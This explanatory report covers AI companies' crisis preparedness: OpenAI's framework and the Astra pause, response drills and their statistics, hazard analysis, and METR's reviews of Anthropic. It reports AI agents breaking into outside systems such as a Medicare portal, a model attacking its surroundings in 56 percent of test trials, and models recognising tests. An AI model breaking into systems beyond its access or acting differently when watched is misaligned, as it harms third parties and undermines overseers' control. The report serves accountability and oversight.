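In August, OpenAI presented its slowdown as a response to both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, linked the two-week training pause specifically to the Hugging Face incident. The framework therefore most clearly affected the work with Astra that fell short of the new standard.

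By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It also judged that the new safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the model was out by the next day. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

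OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The increase is smaller as a share of the company's total computing, because the monitoring covers only part of it. OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the Hugging Face incident, uses tools in training or testing. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use.

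### Did the framework act as a rule or as preparation?

The framework acted as both, though its effect as a rule is easier to see. It called for safeguards during development, and OpenAI stopped work that didn't have them. OpenAI also erred on the side of caution by slowing down before it knew whether Astra had reached the threshold. Its assessors may have felt pressure to find the model safe, as Karnofsky had at Anthropic, but they still reached the inconvenient conclusion after a few days of testing.

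The rule was fairly easy to follow, however. Astra came out four weeks after the announcement, whereas the stop that Karnofsky feared might have lasted years. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. It might have slowed down even without a written rule, because it had just suffered a very public failure. Anthropic later delayed a model for six weeks when no rule required it to. OpenAI has since said that its pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but that doesn't show how long it would have waited if a rival had been about to overtake it.

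OpenAI describes the framework as a way to prepare, saying it wanted "a guide for identifying progress in capability" and for planning what to do next. It had some practice from 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. When the Astra results arrived, OpenAI already had a definition of dangerous cyber capability and an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing it.

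But the safeguards were not ready when a model seemed to reach the Critical level. OpenAI had published its first framework in December 2023, yet much of the work on the model still had to move to more secure systems. With better preparation, less of that work would have had to stop. The incident at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to start hardening those systems in July, which probably also shortened the delay.

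The rule made OpenAI wait for at least part of the time it needed to get ready. The company also applied what it had learned in July by building a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether models would attack surrounding systems when they were supposed to be solving a problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the trials and Astra in none. That is encouraging, but a model might behave differently in a situation nobody thought to test.

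### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework to deal with risks during training as well as after release, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. According to Constantin, most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

The rewrite seems to be unfinished more than three months later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to make such practices official. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses models against the old High and Critical thresholds. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published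 a day later, outlines the company's current safeguards for research, internal use and release, and includes a section on incident response.

OpenAI's practice has therefore moved ahead of its framework. That isn't a serious problem if the framework's value comes from the work it encourages, because staff can use a new alarm before anyone writes it into a policy. It matters more for anyone relying on the rules, because OpenAI could relax a 30-minute deadline in a blog post more easily than one in a framework that Californian law requires it to follow.

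The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face incident. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. OpenAI had put the team in charge of safety drills in 2023. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI was splitting up some of its most relevant expertise when it needed it.

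### A late warning to Australia

In June, an OpenAI agent also broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Those dates don't show which part of OpenAI's preparation failed. If the company found the breach in June, it was very slow to warn the victim. If it found the breach only while reviewing old records after July, the main problem was that it didn't detect the breach sooner. OpenAI's framework called for the company to check whether it should contact outsiders after an incident, but it could do that only once it had noticed the incident.

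The contrast with Hugging Face is still worrying. OpenAI warned Hugging Face within a day of the alert, but Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and had disclosed it publicly. A victim that hasn't noticed a breach depends much more on being told. OpenAI's new disclosure timetable may not get such victims warned sooner, because complex cases involving outsiders generally go on the slowest track. A good response plan would set a separate deadline for private warnings, which could go out much sooner than a public account.

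### Blocked accounts and biological weapons

Anthropic has blocked accounts linked to possible work on biological weapons. It had prepared for this kind of misuse most thoroughly, with classifiers and monitoring that it built largely because of its framework.

The blocking is documented, but the framework's contribution to it is an inference. The inference is fairly strong, because the people reviewing the accounts didn't have to work out during an emergency whether biological weapons were their responsibility. Still, a company without a framework could also close a suspicious account, and Anthropic had other reasons to watch for terrorists.

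The harm that the blocking prevented is harder to estimate. Someone who asks alarming questions about a pathogen may be planning an attack, or may be a legitimate researcher or a curious student. A terrorist might have lacked the skill to use the answers, or might have switched to another company's model after losing the account. A list of blocked accounts also omits users the system missed. The case is good evidence that Anthropic's preparation led to action, but weaker evidence that it stopped an attack.

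### A joint warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made their discoveries while testing unreleased models. According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 to newer standards, which the discoveries don't affect.

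The early warning gave officials time to act. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their own switch. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid. The people who needed to know found out much earlier than in the Medicare case.

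The frameworks may have helped, because they encourage companies to test models for cyber capabilities before release and to build contacts with government agencies. But long before AI companies had frameworks, security researchers were reporting flaws privately before publishing them. OpenAI followed this practice on 6 July, before it understood the larger incident, when it told a software developer about the flaw its agents had exploited. The companies could have handled the cryptography findings the same way by following this practice alone. They also had time to think, because they had found the weaknesses themselves and no attacker was known to be using them.

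## How can an outsider tell whether an AI company is ready?

The best evidence would be a record of surprise drills, timed by someone who doesn't work for the company, with a list of the faults they exposed and the dates when staff fixed them. Outsiders mostly have only the published frameworks, which are weak evidence because a company that would handle a crisis badly can publish one almost as easily as a company that would handle it well.

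Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company is ready. If 90 percent of ready companies and 80 percent of unready ones would publish a good framework, seeing one should raise that estimate only to 33 percent. If the company instead passes a surprise drill that 90 percent of ready companies and 30 percent of unready ones would pass, the estimate should rise to 56 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why scoring the text of a framework more carefully doesn't help much.

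A company may not know how far its practice has drifted from its documents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, reports that a gap in Anthropic's classifiers lasted eleven months before the company noticed it.

### What to measure

An observer with a stopwatch can divide a response into four intervals.

| Interval | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
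|---|---|---|
| Detect | A planted attack begins | Someone on duty recognises that it is serious |
| Decide | Someone recognises the attack | Someone with authority gives an order |
| Halt | Someone gives the order | The last copy of the model stops, or the attacker loses access |
| Notify | Someone recognises the attack | Victims and officials have the facts they need |

A company that publishes only its best interval can look much readier than it is. OpenAI's 35-second figure for a stop, for example, covers only the time after someone gives the order. An average can also mislead by hiding the slowest drill, which matters most. If nine drills take 10 minutes each and the tenth takes five hours, the average is 39 minutes.

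Drills should be unannounced because staff who know the date will be at their desks with an up-to-date contact list. A few people still need to know the date so they can call off the drill if a real emergency starts. Outside observers should choose the time and keep the record, since managers have reasons to pick a quiet week and to remember the drill as having gone well.

The other useful measure is the share of lessons that staff have put into practice by a deadline. It would have clearly shown the work Britain left unfinished after its pandemic exercises. But a company can raise its score by recording only a few easy lessons, so the observers should help write the list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made in the month after it reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Such a list is useful,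 but outsiders can calculate a completion rate only if they also know everything the company decided to do and by when.

### Designing an exercise that outsiders can grade

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies to find out what makes an exercise useful. Its most important advice is to choose one main aim early and let it determine everything else. Most of the exercises reviewed had several aims, such as training staff and assessing them at the same time. These aims can conflict, because a facilitator who helps a confused team improves the training but spoils the assessment. People may also hide mistakes if their bosses are present. An AI company therefore needs separate exercises for training and assessment.

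If the aim is accountability, evaluators need standard measures to compare results over time or between organisations, and enough trained people to work out why a response failed. Standardisation conflicts somewhat with the advice to make scenarios realistic by using the names of real people and organisations, a plausible timescale and confusing early information. A ready-made exercise is easier to repeat elsewhere but less realistic. AI companies could deal with this by using the same four intervals everywhere and fitting the scenario to each company.

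Chambers and colleagues also cite a study of 31 tabletop exercises whose organisers recommended starting from problems that earlier exercises had exposed, rather than from a scenario. For example, if nobody knew who could authorise a shutdown last time, the next exercise should make that decision unavoidable. They also recommend discussing the exercise afterwards with people who have the power to fix what went wrong. One study suggests doing this twice, immediately and again a few weeks later, when participants have had time to think.

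This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Ten of the 15 studies described a single exercise, and much of the advice comes from organisers reflecting on their own work. Only six studies reported enough to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Most of the 15 covered tabletop exercises, and few of the exercises were meant to hold anyone to account.

### How much can drills prove?

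Suppose a company wants to show with 95 percent confidence that its response to a stolen model succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. If its true success rate were 90 percent, it would pass n drills in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, and if the rate were lower, that probability would be smaller. The company therefore needs a run long enough that 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05. That takes 29 successful drills in a row, since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047.

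| Successful drills in a row | Success rate this supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% |
| 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

A company that holds one drill a year would need 29 years to reach 90 percent, and by then the early drills would have involved different staff and models that no longer exist. After five years without a failed drill, it could claim only 55 percent. To allow for one failure, it would need to plan 46 drills instead of 29.

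A failed drill can be much more informative than a successful one. A company whose response works 99 percent of the time would fail only one drill in a hundred, so a single failure is a good reason to doubt that the company is that reliable. Annual drills are also a reasonable way to find common faults. Five drills have a 97 percent chance of revealing a fault that ruins half of all responses, but only a 41 percent chance of revealing one that ruins a tenth of them.

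These calculations assume that the drills are independent and resemble real crises. If the same night shift rehearses the same theft 29 times, the evidence is closer to that from one drill than from 29. Staff also get better with practice, so the early drills no longer reflect how the current team would perform. And if every drill is easier than a real crisis, no number of drills can show that the company is ready.

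Testing each step of a response separately doesn't save work. If the steps are independent, each step of a four-step response has to work 97.4 percent of the time for the whole response to work 90 percent of the time. Showing this for one step takes 114 successes in a row. Engineers could test an automatic cut-off that often in an afternoon, but nobody could test that many times whether a chief executive would give up a week's revenue.

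An outsider can learn more from a few drills if they are timed. If a company has an hour to cut off an attacker and takes 8 to 12 minutes in each of five drills, that is more reassuring than five untimed passes. Graders can also count individual decisions, as American nuclear regulators do, although one team's decisions in the same exercise aren't fully independent.

### Choosing what to rehearse

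No company can hold 29 drills for every crisis it can imagine. Defence and homeland security planners already use capability-based planning to decide what to prepare. They ask which responses would be needed across many scenarios, so they don't have to predict which one will happen.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues chose scenarios for governments to use in preparing for AI crises. They covered four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit all eight combinations. This makes planners consider cases they might otherwise ignore. The US government once derived a list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, and the list was skewed towards terrorism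 because 12 of the scenarios involved it.

The researchers defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model, and listed 65 of them. For each capability in each scenario, they asked three questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then scored how much the capability would help and how much damage its use would cause. A government can apply different priorities to the same ratings. For example, it could look for actions that are useful in many scenarios and do little harm, or only for those that could decide the outcome.

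Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. They judged that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every set of priorities. The exception was when the priority was finding decisive actions. Mobilising institutions then qualified in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model ranked first with 32 percent.

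Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities. If a government had an independent 90 percent chance of having each one ready, it would have all 12 ready only 28 percent of the time. A government that prepares most of what it needs may therefore still fail, as Louisiana's rescuers did when they had boats but no buses.

The researchers treat these results as illustrations. They rated each capability themselves, at most twice, and often had to guess because no government had ever tried the action. Another team would have chosen different scenarios. The method also identifies what governments need, but not what any government has or when to start preparing. Rating everything properly would take thousands of expert judgements.

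Many crises would require an AI company to find every copy of a model, so a long series of drills in that one task would be worthwhile.

Hazard analysis can then supply the details. Mylius (2025) points out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but don't describe a structured way of finding hazards. STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) is one such method, used in aviation and other hazardous industries. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, map who or what controls each part of the system, ask how each control action could cause harm, and then work out what could lead to each harmful action.

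An action can go wrong in four ways: nobody takes it, someone takes it wrongly, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or too briefly. Mylius applies this to an imaginary company whose AI agent might leak secret code. The team in charge might fail to shut the agent down, shut it down when nothing has leaked, act too late, or keep it switched off long after fixing the problem. The company could run a drill for each of these failures. A drill with a false alarm is easy to forget, but without one, staff may learn that every drill ends in a shutdown.

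Mylius also gives the example of a human reviewer who wrongly clears malicious work. An exercise could include a mistaken all-clear from a trusted colleague, to see whether anyone questions it. OpenAI's responders might have benefited from such practice before they let the June test continue.

Google has tried using STPA to find reliability problems in its own services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and the company estimates that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius's analysis is a demonstration on paper, so it doesn't show how many AI incidents the method would prevent.

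### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can also examine a company's own evidence. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low six months earlier. METR published its response on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

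The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could check whether the report's evidence supported its conclusion and see examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, but they couldn't independently check how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments.

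Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. Limited abilities offer little lasting reassurance, because the models are improving quickly. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

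That last finding matters most for readiness because weak monitoring slows detection. The public couldn't have learned about it from the published report. But the review assessed risk and did not measure how quickly Anthropic would respond to an incident.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then checked roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

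In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026). METR had argued in June that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was more promising than assessing individual models at release (METR, 2026). Regular company-wide assessments would also suit testing for readiness, because a company's ability to respond to a crisis can change between releases.

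Better access hasn't settled every question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

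*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who couldn't audit a company under such conditions. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its findings are too lenient. METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, for instance, it said that [an earlier risk report's section on automated research] did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

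### Can companies rehearse for the test?

A company that knows how inspectors will grade it can practise only what they grade. This does little harm if the test resembles a real crisis, because a team that practises until it can cut off attackers quickly has learned something useful. But staff can also learn habits that suit only the test, as American nuclear staff did when nearly every exercise ended with a large release of radiation. Inspectors can reduce this risk by drawing scenarios from a large collection that includes false alarms, and by keeping their choice secret.

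It is harder to stop people from recognising a drill. An engineer who suspects that an attack isn't real may shut down a model without hesitation, because no customers will complain. Researchers who test AI models have a similar problem. In March, METR raised the concern that models can recognise a test, which makes good results less convincing (METR, 2026). Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

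Some drills should have real consequences, such as taking a model offline for a few minutes for a small share of customers. Inspectors can also compare drills with the company's response to minor real incidents. If staff take ten minutes to halt a planted attack but three hours to halt a real one, the drill times are a poor guide to how quickly the company would respond in a crisis.

### Could openness help attackers?

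Publishing an unfixed weakness can help an attacker, such as a terrorist who wants to know which users have no filters or a thief who wants to know which night shift is slowest to answer alarms. Mengesha and colleagues considered the same worry about listing gaps in governments' defences. They replied that their scenarios came from published sources, that they described what governments do rather than how to attack them, and that a capable adversary could infer the gaps anyway. The last point is less convincing for a company, because outsiders can't easily infer how its internal systems work.

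When a drill exposes a weakness, a company could give inspectors the details immediately and publish them once it has fixed the problem, with a deadline so that it can't delay forever. In the meantime, it could publish how many drills it had held, the range of response times and the share of lessons it had acted on. If the response times revealed a dangerous weakness, it could withhold them until it had fixed that too.

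In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no accepted standard to apply and other researchers need to see the evidence too. This argument is weaker for drills, because an observer can time a shutdown without such methods. But outsiders would still need to know enough about the scenario to judge whether it was a serious test.

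Anthropic gave METR a different reason for its redactions. It wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may justify hiding details of how AI accelerates Anthropic's research, but knowing how quickly staff answer an alarm would do little to help a rival build a better model.
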